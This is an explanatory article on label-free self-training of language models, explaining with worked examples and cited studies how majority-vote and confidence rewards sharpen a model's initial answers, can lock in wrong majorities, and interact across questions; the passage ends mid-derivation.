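# Risks of models that train themselves without labels: drift, gamed majority votes, and how to monitor them

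## How a model trains on its own answers

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Developers first fit the parameters to a large body of text, then commonly improve the model by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model answers questions, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded answers more probable. For a mathematics problem, the scoring rule usually compares the model's answer with an answer key.

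Since 2025, several research groups have trained models without an answer key. Their programs sample many answers to the same question, treat the most frequent one as correct, and reward agreement with it. A model that keeps updating its own parameters on signals it produces itself, with little or no human labelling, is called self-evolving. Such training often raises accuracy at first. But no step checks the answers against the truth, so a consistent error can earn the same reward as a correct answer.

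### One question, eight answers

Suppose a model is training on the question "How many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 6 or by 9?" There are 16 multiples of 6 and 11 multiples of 9, and 5 numbers are multiples of both, so the correct answer is 22. The training program doesn't have this answer. It samples eight responses from the model, each with some reasoning and a final answer. Four responses end in 22. Two end in 27 because they add 16 and 11 without subtracting the overlap. One ends in 21 after a slip, and one ends in 16 because it counts only the multiples of 6.

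The program extracts the final answers and counts them. The most frequent is 22, so 22 becomes the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if it ends in 22 and 0 otherwise. The average reward in the group is 4/8, or 0.5. The update depends on each response's advantage, which *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) defines as the response's reward minus the average reward for that question.

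| Final answer | Responses | Reward of each | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 27 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 21 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The program then moves the parameters in the direction of the average of A(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the eight responses, where A(y) is the advantage of response y and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y in reply to question x. This makes the four responses ending in 22 somewhat more probable and the other four less probable. Some algorithms also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.5, which turns them into +1 and −1.

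Later the program returns to the question with the updated model. If five of eight responses now end in 22, the average reward is 0.625, and the advantages are +0.375 for the majority and −0.625 for the rest. Once all eight agree, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the vote on this question no longer changes the parameters.

The rewards are calculated the same way whether or not 22 is correct. If four responses had failed to account for the overlap and only two had accounted for it, 27 would have received +0.5 and the correct answer −0.5. The vote counts only final answers, but the reward applies to the whole response, so a response that reaches 22 through faulty reasoning receives the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

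Real training runs repeat the procedure over hundreds or thousands of questions. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per update and sampled 32 responses to each. They excluded responses without a readable final answer from the vote, and dropped a question if none of its responses had one. They say the vote requires no extra computation, because reinforcement learning with an answer key already samples a group of responses per question.

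### Terms and measures

A policy is a model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is a response sampled from the policy during training. A gold label, or ground truth, is a correct answer known independently of the model. A pseudo-label is an answer taken from the model's own outputs and used as the correct answer in training. In the example, 22 is both the gold label and the pseudo-label. The example uses the majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to each rollout whose final answer is the most frequent in its group and 0 to the others.

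Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and equals the sum of −p log p over outcomes with probabilities p. The shares in the example (one half, one quarter, one eighth, one eighth) have an entropy of 1.75 bits, and unanimous answers have an entropy of zero. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from a reference model, usually the one from which training began. It is the average of log(current probability / reference probability) over responses drawn from the current model. If the probability of answering 22 started at one half and training raised it to one, the divergence over final answers would be log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. The experiments generally compute both quantities over tokens (the word fragments that make up the model's text) or over whole responses. Trainers often add a small penalty for KL divergence to discourage large departures from the starting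 model.

Researchers also measure accuracy in two ways. Pass@1 is the accuracy of one sampled answer, estimated by averaging over many samples, and maj@k is the accuracy of the majority answer among k samples. On the example question, pass@1 is 50 percent and maj@8 is 100 percent. If the correct answer were 27, the same eight responses would give a pass@1 of 25 percent and a maj@8 of zero. Majority-vote training can be seen as an attempt to raise pass@1 to the level of maj@k, and it has the most room to improve a model where maj@k is well above pass@1.

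### Why train without labels

The usual training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs questions with checkable answers. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the developers of models such as DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 achieved their results in mathematics, coding and science by scaling up this supervised method. Further progress requires harder questions, and producing reliable answers to them takes expensive human work.

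Labels cost money, but the larger problem is that there may be nobody left who can supply correct answers as models match or exceed experts in a specialised field. Shafayat and colleagues argue that superhuman performance will ultimately require training in settings where humans do not know the correct solutions. Unlabelled questions are cheap, and a user who wants a particular set of them answered can train the model on that set.

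Researchers test label-free training on problems whose answers they know. They withhold the answers during training, then use them to check the results. Applying those results to questions that no human can answer, the case that motivates the method, is therefore an extrapolation.

### From pseudo-labels to votes

Self-training, in which a classifier learns from a few labelled examples, labels more examples itself and trains on those too, has been used since the 1960s, and its main fault has long been known. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this fault confirmation bias, a term they take from earlier work. The network overfits to incorrect pseudo-labels, so it grows more confident in its own mistakes and becomes harder to correct. They measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes,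 with labels for only 500 training images. Naive pseudo-labelling gave a validation error of 52.44 percent. Training on blends of two images and their labels, called mixup, cut this to 32.10 percent. When they also put at least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100, instead of the usual one or so, the error fell to 13.68 percent. Much of the improvement thus came from showing the network correct labels more often, which is impossible in a pure majority-vote loop because it has no labelled examples.

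According to *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers first used majority voting to answer questions, by sampling several answers from a language model and returning the most common one. They then used the vote to select responses for further training, and later trained models to prefer the most-voted answer to the least-voted one. These training methods typically ran for one round or a few. In the reinforcement-learning version, the current model generates the pseudo-labels at every step, so each update can change the labels that the next one uses.

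### Test-time reinforcement learning

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in *TTRL* (2025). They ran the loop described above on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then scored the model on the same questions. Reusing the questions is less of a problem than it may sound, because no answers leak into training and the stated aim is to do well on the questions at hand. However, the headline figures therefore describe adaptation to a known set of questions.

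Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, slightly more than tripled its pass@1 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition. This rise of about 211 percent is the most quoted figure. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 32.7 to 73.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

On every benchmark the team used to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training, the trained model's pass@1, averaged over 64 samples, was higher than the original model's majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples (maj@64). This suggests that training did more than teach the model to give its original majority answer in a single attempt. The team attributes the gain to updating the pseudo-labels during training, because the majority votes improve as the model does. They also trained the 7B model on MATH-500 with the true answers, as a practical upper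 bound, and the label-free run's accuracy curve came close to that of the labeled run.

The gains shrank as problems became harder. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent on the easiest level and from 22.3 to 39.2 percent on the hardest. Before training, the model failed about three quarters of the problems at both levels, so it was probably failing for some reason besides difficulty. Its average response on the easiest level also shortened from 2,339 tokens to 624 during training. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to stop and state an answer in the expected form, which is useful but a smaller achievement than learning mathematics.

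AIME 2024 is also a short test, with only 30 problems. In the notes to their public code, Zuo and colleagues report three runs scored on a single, most-probable answer per question. Two reached 43.3 percent and one reached 46.7, a difference of one correct answer. Some runs failed on this benchmark, with entropy that stayed high throughout, and the team traced the failures to settings such as the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into each response) and the batch size. A user with only unlabelled questions couldn't check which settings raised accuracy, as researchers with an answer key can, and would have to choose them some other way.

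Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on other competitions. On two of the collections, self-training matched the peak accuracy of training with gold labels. On the third, the 17,398 problems of DAPO, it kept pace early and reached about 75 percent of the final gold-label result before accuracy collapsed. Peak accuracy was roughly double the base model's on all three. In a study by He and colleagues, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, also matched gold-label training early on and later declined. The early gains are therefore real and extend to questions the model has not practised on, at least for Qwen models on competition mathematics.

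Training on majority votes assumes that the most frequent answer is correct. Wu, Tan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Majority Voting* that this assumption frequently fails in complex reasoning, where correct solutions are often in the minority and the vote undervalues them.

### Other rewards a model can compute for itself

A majority vote is one kind of intrinsic reward, which He et al. define as a reward that comes solely from the model. They distinguish rewards for agreement among several responses from rewards for confidence within a single response. The table describes common examples in words.

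| Reward | Value for a response |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most frequent in the group, otherwise 0 |
| Semantic clustering | Share of the group's responses that fall in the same cluster of meaning |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the next-token probabilities along the response |
| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over all tokens and the model's next-token probabilities |
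| Sequence probability | Product of the probabilities of its tokens |

The last three need no final answer that a program can extract and compare. They reward the model for putting much of its probability on few tokens, on the assumption that a confident response is more likely to be right. Voting similarly assumes that a consistent answer is more likely to be right. Some variants of voting try to make agreement harder to reach. One also collects the model's answers to a rephrased version of the question, and another pools the votes of several models.

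Exact votes don't work for translations or summaries, since two good ones seldom match word for word. Jiang and colleagues vote by meaning instead. They sample 64 responses, convert each into a vector with a separate small embedding model, keep the largest cluster, and score every response in it by its average similarity to the others. The model then trains to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. This preference training uses pairs prepared beforehand, whereas TTRL keeps voting throughout training. On German-to-English translation, Qwen-7B improved from 16.42 to 20.19 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, while Llama-8B barely moved, from 20.22 to 20.76. When the same preference training used entropy, a measure of the model's confidence, in place of the vote, Qwen-7B fell to 7.32 and Llama-8B to zero, so confidence and agreement are evidently not interchangeable.

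A model can also grade its own work. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, prompt the model to evaluate its answer and use the verdict as the reward. They argue that evaluating a text is easier than writing one. As evidence, they report that a model asked to build sentences from given words was more accurate at judging whether a sentence met the requirement than at writing one that did. The comparison is somewhat tilted towards judging, because a lucky guess is far more likely to give a correct yes-or-no verdict than a correct sentence. Still, with models of 80 million to 3 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on BigBench-hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 31.23 to 37.09 percent.

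Some systems also generate their own questions. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, trains on them with an intrinsic reward. In R-Zero, one of the systems He and colleagues describe, the proposer gets the highest reward for problems on which the solver's confidence is near 50 percent, and a penalty for repeating problems. This design aims to provide a steady supply of problems at the edge of the solver's ability, but it leaves the model in control of both the problems and the grading.

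### Rewards that come from elsewhere

How answers are marked matters most here. A system called Absolute Zero also generates its own tasks, but these are programming tasks, and the reward depends on the result of running the code. He et al. class such rewards as external. Their examples include proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step of a formal proof, and integration problems, where a formula is hard to find but easy to test numerically at a few points. Human-written text can also provide the reward, for example when a model is rewarded for correctly predicting the next token of a document. In each case, a response that contradicts the outside evidence gets no reward, however many other responses agree with it.

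He et al. classify self-verification, in which the model checks its own arithmetic, under the external approach because checking is easier than solving. Here the reward counts as intrinsic, because the verdict still comes from the model being trained.

The results above come from published experiments, mostly on open models of at most 8 billion parameters, and do not show whether any company trains a commercial model on its own majority votes. According to He and colleagues, the leading models use ground-truth training, but a developer could combine the two methods. The technical barrier is low. Zuo and colleagues released their code, ran all their experiments on eight A100 graphics processors, and describe TTRL as quick to implement by modifying the reward function of an existing training program.

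## Why rewarding agreement strengthens what the model already believes

In the eight-answer example, the update made 22 more probable only because 22 was already the most frequent answer. If the program keeps training on that question, the model assigns more and more probability to the answers it favoured at the start. Researchers call this sharpening. A short calculation shows how strong it can be, assuming that training on one question has no effect on any other.

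### What one vote does to the odds

Suppose the program takes a vote, keeps the resulting rewards fixed, and then optimises the model completely against them. He and colleagues analyse this case for the standard training objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is

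π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve the second formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the first. The objective becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum lies at π = π*.

Under a majority vote, r(y) is either 1 or 0. The optimisation therefore multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β), multiplies the others by 1, and rescales the total. If p is the majority answer's share before the optimisation and p′ its share afterwards, then

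p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of the majority answer, so each full optimisation adds exactly 1/β to the log of those odds.

If β = 1 and an answer has a share of 0.40, the largest in its group, its odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying the odds by e, about 2.72, raises them to 1.81, which is a share of 0.64. A second round of voting and optimisation raises the share to 0.83, and a third raises it to 0.93.

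These increments add up only because He and colleagues reset the reference model to the current model in each round. If the reference stayed fixed at the starting model and the majority didn't change, every round would have the same target of 0.64. In practice, a fixed reference gives little protection because trainers use weak penalties. He and colleagues used no penalty by default. They also tried β = 0.005, for which the formula multiplies the odds by e^200, so even a fixed reference permits near-certainty. That penalty delayed the decline in accuracy by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic.

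The formula multiplies the frequency of every response with the winning answer by the same factor, so if a quarter of those responses used faulty reasoning before the vote, a quarter still do afterward. The losing answers also shrink by a common factor, so the answer 27 remains twice as frequent as 21.

Real training changes the model less at each step than the formula allows, because the program takes only one gradient step between votes. If a step covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum, a share of 0.40 rises to about 0.42 instead of 0.64. The share still moves in the same direction on average, but the outcome depends on many votes, which matters when two answers have similar shares.

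Confidence rewards sharpen the model slightly differently. When the reward is the average log-probability of a response's tokens, one full optimisation raises the probability of each response to a power greater than 1 and then rescales. With a power of 1.5, a 4-to-1 ratio between the probabilities of two equally long responses becomes 8 to 1. Unlike a majority vote, which promotes one answer and leaves the ratios among the others unchanged, this reward widens every ratio. He et al. sketch a proof for rewards that rise with the model's own probability for a response. The sketch doesn't cover self-certainty, because an improbable response can also score highly on it, but they expect it to sharpen the model too.

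### Convergence to the first majority

He et al. prove that repeated votes can drive the share of one answer to 1 if every vote elects the same answer as the first (majority stability) and every update increases that answer's share (effective learning). The policy then converges to the starting model restricted to responses that end in that answer. If every update reached its optimum, the gap to 1 would eventually shrink each round to e^(−1/β) of its previous size, or about 37 percent for β = 1.

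As first stated, the second assumption is too weak for the conclusion, because a share can rise at every step and still level off at 0.6, for example. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Neither version requires the first majority to be correct.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The most common answer to each problem started with between 7 and 15 percent of the votes, so "majority" here means the largest group, not more than half. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and reached 98.5 to 99.8 percent after 50 steps on all four problems. The winning answer never changed. On one problem, its share rose from 13 percent to 39 percent in ten steps and 91 percent in twenty.

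A harsher experiment reused the rewards from the first vote for 1,024 updates, using 1,024 questions with eight rollouts each. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on three competition sets fell to zero. The formula covers only the training questions, so it cannot explain the drop in accuracy, which depends on how an update for one question changes the answers to others.

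### Twenty-five problems, trained one at a time

To test how often this kind of training corrects a mistake on the question it trains on, He et al. trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes with eight rollouts per pass. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, so the experiment tests confidence-based sharpening and applies to majority votes only by analogy. They tracked the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next token.

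Training changed the model's greedy answer from wrong to right on 2 of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on 1. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in its original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The model also ended up highly confident in its new answers to the three problems that changed.

Training pulls the model towards its highest-reward response, which can differ from its greedy answer, the single most probable path. This explains the direction of the changes. On the two problems that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward response was usually correct. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

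Correcting only 2 problems in 25 can be consistent with the doubled and tripled accuracies of the published runs, because pass@1 is an average over samples. A model whose greedy answer is correct may give that answer in only 60 percent of its samples, and sharpening can raise this to nearly 100 percent without changing the greedy answer. The 22 unchanged problems may therefore include large gains in pass@1, along with equally large losses where the correct answer began in the minority. Some training also improved answers to problems outside the training set, which the one-question account does not cover.

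### When two answers start almost level

The assumption of majority stability is weakest when two answers are close. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers, with shares of 0.52 and 0.48, and the program samples eight responses and breaks ties at random. A binomial calculation shows that the less common answer wins the vote 46 percent of the time. If it won and the program then optimised fully with β = 1, its share would rise from 0.48 to 0.72, and it would win the next vote 89 percent of the time. Even with 1,024 rollouts, as in the four-problem check, the less common answer would win one initial vote in ten.

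When gradient steps are small, no single vote decides the outcome. It depends on many votes, and *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely each outcome is. Each possible answer has a score called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to e raised to that logit. The gap between two logits therefore equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, the gap is about 0.08.

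After each vote, the winner's logit rises in proportion to f(1 − f), where f is the winner's share of the sample. Every other answer's logit falls in proportion to f times that answer's own share. In the eight-answer example, f is 0.5, which gives +0.25 for 22, −0.125 for 27, and −0.0625 each for 21 and 16. Training multiplies these numbers by a small effective step, η. With η = 0.02, one vote widens the gap between the logits of 22 and 27 by 0.0075, so a few votes alone do not decide the outcome.

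An answer that is ahead wins more votes, and each win extends its lead, so on average the lead grows at an increasing pace. The votes are also random, because each one uses only a handful of responses. Near a tie, the average growth is slow, and chance has more effect on the lead. Once one answer is clearly ahead, the average growth outweighs chance, and an occasional lost vote makes little difference.

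Early luck therefore counts for more than late luck. A chance advantage gained in the first votes grows along with the gap, while the same advantage gained later is a small addition to a large lead. Hwang and colleagues add up the randomness of all the votes, discounting each one by the growth that has already taken place before it. The result is a single constant, σ̄. For an initial gap ζ₀, they prove that as the step becomes small,

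P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Y > ζ₀ / (√η · σ̄)),

where Y is a standard normal random variable. In other words, the runner-up wins if a normally distributed shock is larger than its initial deficit. In this limit answers that start clearly behind the two leaders never win.

Hwang and colleagues simulated a question with ten options and two close leaders, using eight samples per vote and η = 0.02. The runner-up won in 30 percent of the runs, matching the law. A normal variable exceeds 0.52 standard deviations with that probability, so the favourite's lead equalled about half a standard deviation of noise. In 90 percent of 4,000 simulated runs, the leader last changed long before the median run reached lock-in, which they define as one answer reaching a fixed high probability.

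The formula implies that the learning rate η affects which answer wins as well as how soon. If η falls to a quarter, the same lead equals 1.05 standard deviations and the runner-up's chance drops from 30 to about 15 percent. Smaller steps average over more votes and so make the initial leader more likely to win, which helps when the leader is correct but hurts when the correct answer is a close second.

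### How shared parameters shift the odds

So far we have assumed that training can adjust each answer's logit separately. In a neural network, all the logits depend on the same parameters, so an update that raises one logit also changes the others. A matrix called the kernel describes how strongly the logits of each pair of answers move together. Hwang and colleagues show that this coupling can make an answer that started out less likely become the most likely one.

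Suppose options B and D lead, with B slightly ahead. Both gain at the expense of the eight trailing options, whose logits the updates push down. If B is more closely coupled to the trailing options than D is, B's logit falls with them. A tie between B and D then favors D, and B needs a certain lead to have an equal chance of winning.

In the formula, this adds a shift to the initial gap. Lowering the learning rate reduces the random noise but not the shift, so with small steps the coupling determines the outcome of most close contests, and randomness matters only near the new boundary. The median shift in the experiments, in standard deviations of the noise, was 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.73 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 1.12 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In the earlier illustration, a shift of 0.73 against the favourite would raise the runner-up's chance of winning from 30 to about 58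 percent.

### Forecasting the winner before training

To test the theory, Hwang and colleagues trained the same three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with up to ten options per question. They selected 500 ten-option questions for each model, excluding any on which one option already had a probability of 0.95 or more. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the most probable option was wrong and the second most probable was right on 113 of the 500. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. Training used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. In the main experiments, each run trained on one question and stopped when a letter reached a probability of 0.95.

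Before any training, the team measured the kernel for each question, simulated the race 2,000 times with that kernel held constant, and finalized the resulting forecasts. They then compared these forecasts with those of a statistical model that predicted the winner from the initial gap, the largest probability and the entropy. The statistical model had an advantage because it was fitted to the outcomes of the actual runs, while the simulation used no fitted numbers.

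The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. The simulation beat the fitted model by 0.057 to 0.084 across model sizes, two model families and several training settings. On runs where the two leaders stayed ahead of the rest, the formula with the kernel shift came within about 0.002 of the simulation. Without the shift, the formula scored between 0.17 and 0.27, which for some models is no better than always forecasting 50 percent. The coupling between answers is therefore a large part of the explanation.

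The forecasts rank the questions well, but their probabilities are less reliable. The probabilities were too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the 7-billion-parameter one, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim that they are calibrated. The two-leader law also fails when three or more letters are close. A check before training identified these cases, in which a third letter won 31 to 61 percent of the time.

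Hwang and colleagues also trained on sets of 2 to 64 questions together and continued some of these runs for 300 steps. The continued runs contained 1,792 questions on which a letter had reached 0.95, and no other letter overtook it on any of them. This is strong evidence that lock-in lasts under the tested conditions, but those conditions are narrow. The answers were single tokens from a fixed list, the training used LoRA, and the objective had no KL penalty, no clipping of large updates and no term to encourage exploration. They leave open whether lock-in also lasts with long reasoning or free-form answers.

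Training several questions together also made the initially leading answer win less often. In sets of 64, it won on 68 percent of the questions, compared with 83 percent for the same questions without shared parameters. The simulation with shared parameters had predicted 67 percent.

### The window in which a correct answer disappears

Evidence for longer answers comes from mathematics. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on four sets of competition problems, with 64 responses in each vote. The "extinction window" is the early period in which the correct answer still wins some votes or survives as a sizeable minority, before training suppresses it.

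The team measured the window by counting how often the correct answer won the vote on problems where the model's accuracy fell substantially and problems it never learned to solve. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58 percent of these votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. The window lasted for roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on the harder AIME problems.

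Part of this decline follows from the selection, because a curve for problems that ended with wrong answers must finish low. The decline's high starting point and early timing are more informative, since they show that many of these problems could have ended with correct answers. The timing also agrees with the race calculation. Among problems whose accuracy later fell substantially, only about 30 percent still had a wrong-answer share below one half in the early phase.

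A correct answer can recover even when the model gives a wrong answer more than half the time, although Lin and colleagues describe such a wrong answer as locked in. With two possible answers and 64 responses per vote, a correct answer that the model gives 45 percent of the time still wins about one vote in five. Its chance of winning falls gradually as the model gives it less often, and no particular frequency makes recovery impossible.

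To count the losses, they compared each problem's accuracy at the first three checkpoints with its accuracy at the last five. A problem was "Degraded" if accuracy began at 0.5 or higher and fell by more than 0.2. It was "Learned" if accuracy rose from below 0.15 to at least 0.5. The table shows the results of ordinary majority-vote training, in percent.

| Model and problem set | Degraded | Learned | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
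|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 53.8 | 0.2 | 43.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 12.0 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 13.8 | 0.6 | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | 1.2 | 0.0 | 43.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 52.9 | 89.1 |

Lin and colleagues report that, across the three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 21.6 percent of problems degraded and 0.7 percent were learned, a ratio of 31 to 1. They conclude that the gains in accuracy are largely an illusion of learning. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance because the two categories have different thresholds. A fall from 0.9 to 0.65 can count as degraded, but a rise from 0.2 to 1.0 is classified as "Marginal Stable" instead of learned. Qwen3-4B gained 36 points of pass@1 on MATH-500 with only 0.4 percent of problems counted as learned, so the "learned" category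 misses most of the improvement.

A problem can also count as "degraded" while most of the model's answers to it are still correct, as when the correct share falls from 0.9 to 0.65. The losses were severe for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, where degraded problems fell by 0.63 on average, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy. Combined with the reported categories, it implies a final accuracy of at most about 45 percent, while the reported pass@1 is 52.1. The two numbers may come from different checkpoints or different samples.

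The exact proportions are therefore less reliable than the pattern across models. Losses were most common in models that could solve many problems some of the time but few reliably. Very weak models had few correct answers to lose, and strong ones started with correct majority answers. Lin and colleagues also report that models rarely recovered on problems where they had got worse. They use changes in the majority answer from step to step as an early warning.

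### More votes do not correct a wrong majority

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why sampling more responses makes majority votes more reliable on some questions and less reliable on others. It separates two causes of a wrong label. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, in which case even an unlimited number of samples would produce a wrong label. Or its most likely answer may be correct, but a wrong answer happens to appear more often in the responses sampled.

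The analysis assumes two possible answers and an odd number m of independent rollouts. If the model's probability of answering correctly differs from one half by γ, the probability that the majority vote picks the model's less likely answer is at most exp(−2mγ²). This probability falls quickly as m grows, so the label almost certainly matches the answer the model already favors, whether or not that answer is correct.

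The bound is loose. For a correct share of 0.60 and 63 rollouts, it allows up to a 28 percent chance of a wrong label, but the true chance is 5 percent. The next table gives this probability calculated directly from the binomial distribution, with ties broken at random.

| Correct answer's share | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 29% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.52 | 46% | 41% | 38% |
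| 0.48 | 54% | 59% | 62% |
| 0.40 | 71% | 87% | 95% |

With a correct share of 0.40, eight rollouts give the right label 29 percent of the time, and each of those votes moves the model towards the correct answer. With 64 rollouts, this happens only 5 percent of the time, because a larger sample reduces chance corrections as well as chance errors. On questions with many possible answers, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes, for example with 30 percent if every wrong answer has less. In both cases, more samples make it more certain that the model's most common answer becomes the label.

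A model that is confidently wrong produces the same lopsided votes as one that is confidently right, and Wang and colleagues conclude that telling them apart generally requires outside supervision. Their training method therefore addresses only the sampling error, by making more cautious updates when the leading answer has a small share of the votes. The method trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and it equalled or beat the best of three label-free competitors in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. In an ablation with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on AMC, accuracy was 45.8 percent with the adjustment for vote share and 42.0 percent without it.

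He and colleagues also found that sample size mattered when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. Accuracy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer remained stable for a full pass through the data. They suggest that larger samples strengthen the signal in favour of the majority. But the factor e^(1/β) in their formula does not depend on the number of rollouts, so the formula alone does not predict the difference. A plausible reason, based on the binomial calculation, is that questions with wrong majorities receive wrong labels more consistently when there are more rollouts. He and colleagues recorded the collapse of the whole model and did not isolate this cause.

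## When wrong votes cancel out and when they add up

The calculations in the previous section mostly treat each question separately, so in them training can replace a wrong majority only through lucky votes near a tie. But published runs have replaced many wrong majorities. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites the TTRL run on MATH-500, which raised the majority accuracy (maj@64) of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.4 to 85.2 percent. At least 94 of the 500 questions must have gained a correct majority, most likely because the model also trained on the other questions.

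### Wrong answers that helped elsewhere

He et al. tested whether training on one question can correct another. They chose six MATH-500 problems on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's highest-reward response was usually wrong, and trained the model on each problem separately, using the same settings and confidence reward as in their 25-problem experiment. Training therefore mostly strengthened wrong answers. But the model's greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set.

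The two test problems were favourable cases. They are the two that improved in the 25-problem experiment, where the model's highest-reward responses to them were already mostly correct, so a little more confidence was enough to improve its answers. The result shows that sharpening spreads between questions, but not that a model can learn correct mathematics from wrong answers.

In another experiment, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem and selected 32 problems on which more than 40 percent of the responses gave the same wrong answer. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these problems, labeling each by majority vote over eight rollouts. In a few early steps, one or two of the votes gave a correct label, and after 100 steps none did. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

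He and colleagues suggest that the model did not collapse because it memorised a few answers without changing its general behaviour. This doesn't explain the gains, which may have come from the model learning to present its answers properly. Even a wrong label can teach a model to finish with a readable answer, which helps on every question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems labelled with wrong answers from the same model, after removing labels that turned out to be correct. The trained model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box, and it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels.

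### Many questions share one update

Wilson and colleagues give a more general explanation. Each question in a batch contributes a gradient, a list of parameter changes that would make its rewarded responses more probable. The training program adds up these gradients and updates the parameters once. The labels of all the other questions therefore also affect how the model answers a mislabeled question, and they can outweigh the wrong label.

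They measured that influence by taking a small step along one question's gradient in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. This changed the model's responses to that question less than twice as much as an equal step along another question's gradient did. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in its responses, on two Qwen models and one Llama model. This figure somewhat understates the contribution because the measure grows with the square of the step, so a share of 0.4 percent corresponds to a push about 6 percent as strong as that of the whole batch.

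In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct response. Wilson and colleagues calculated the effect of a small step along the majority-vote update. On 82 percent of these questions, the step would make correct responses more likely, even though the question's own label was wrong.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G_mv be the update based on majority votes, and G_gold the update that the same responses would give with gold labels. The two differ only because of questions with wrong majorities. Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

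G_mv = (1 − β) · G_gold + E⊥

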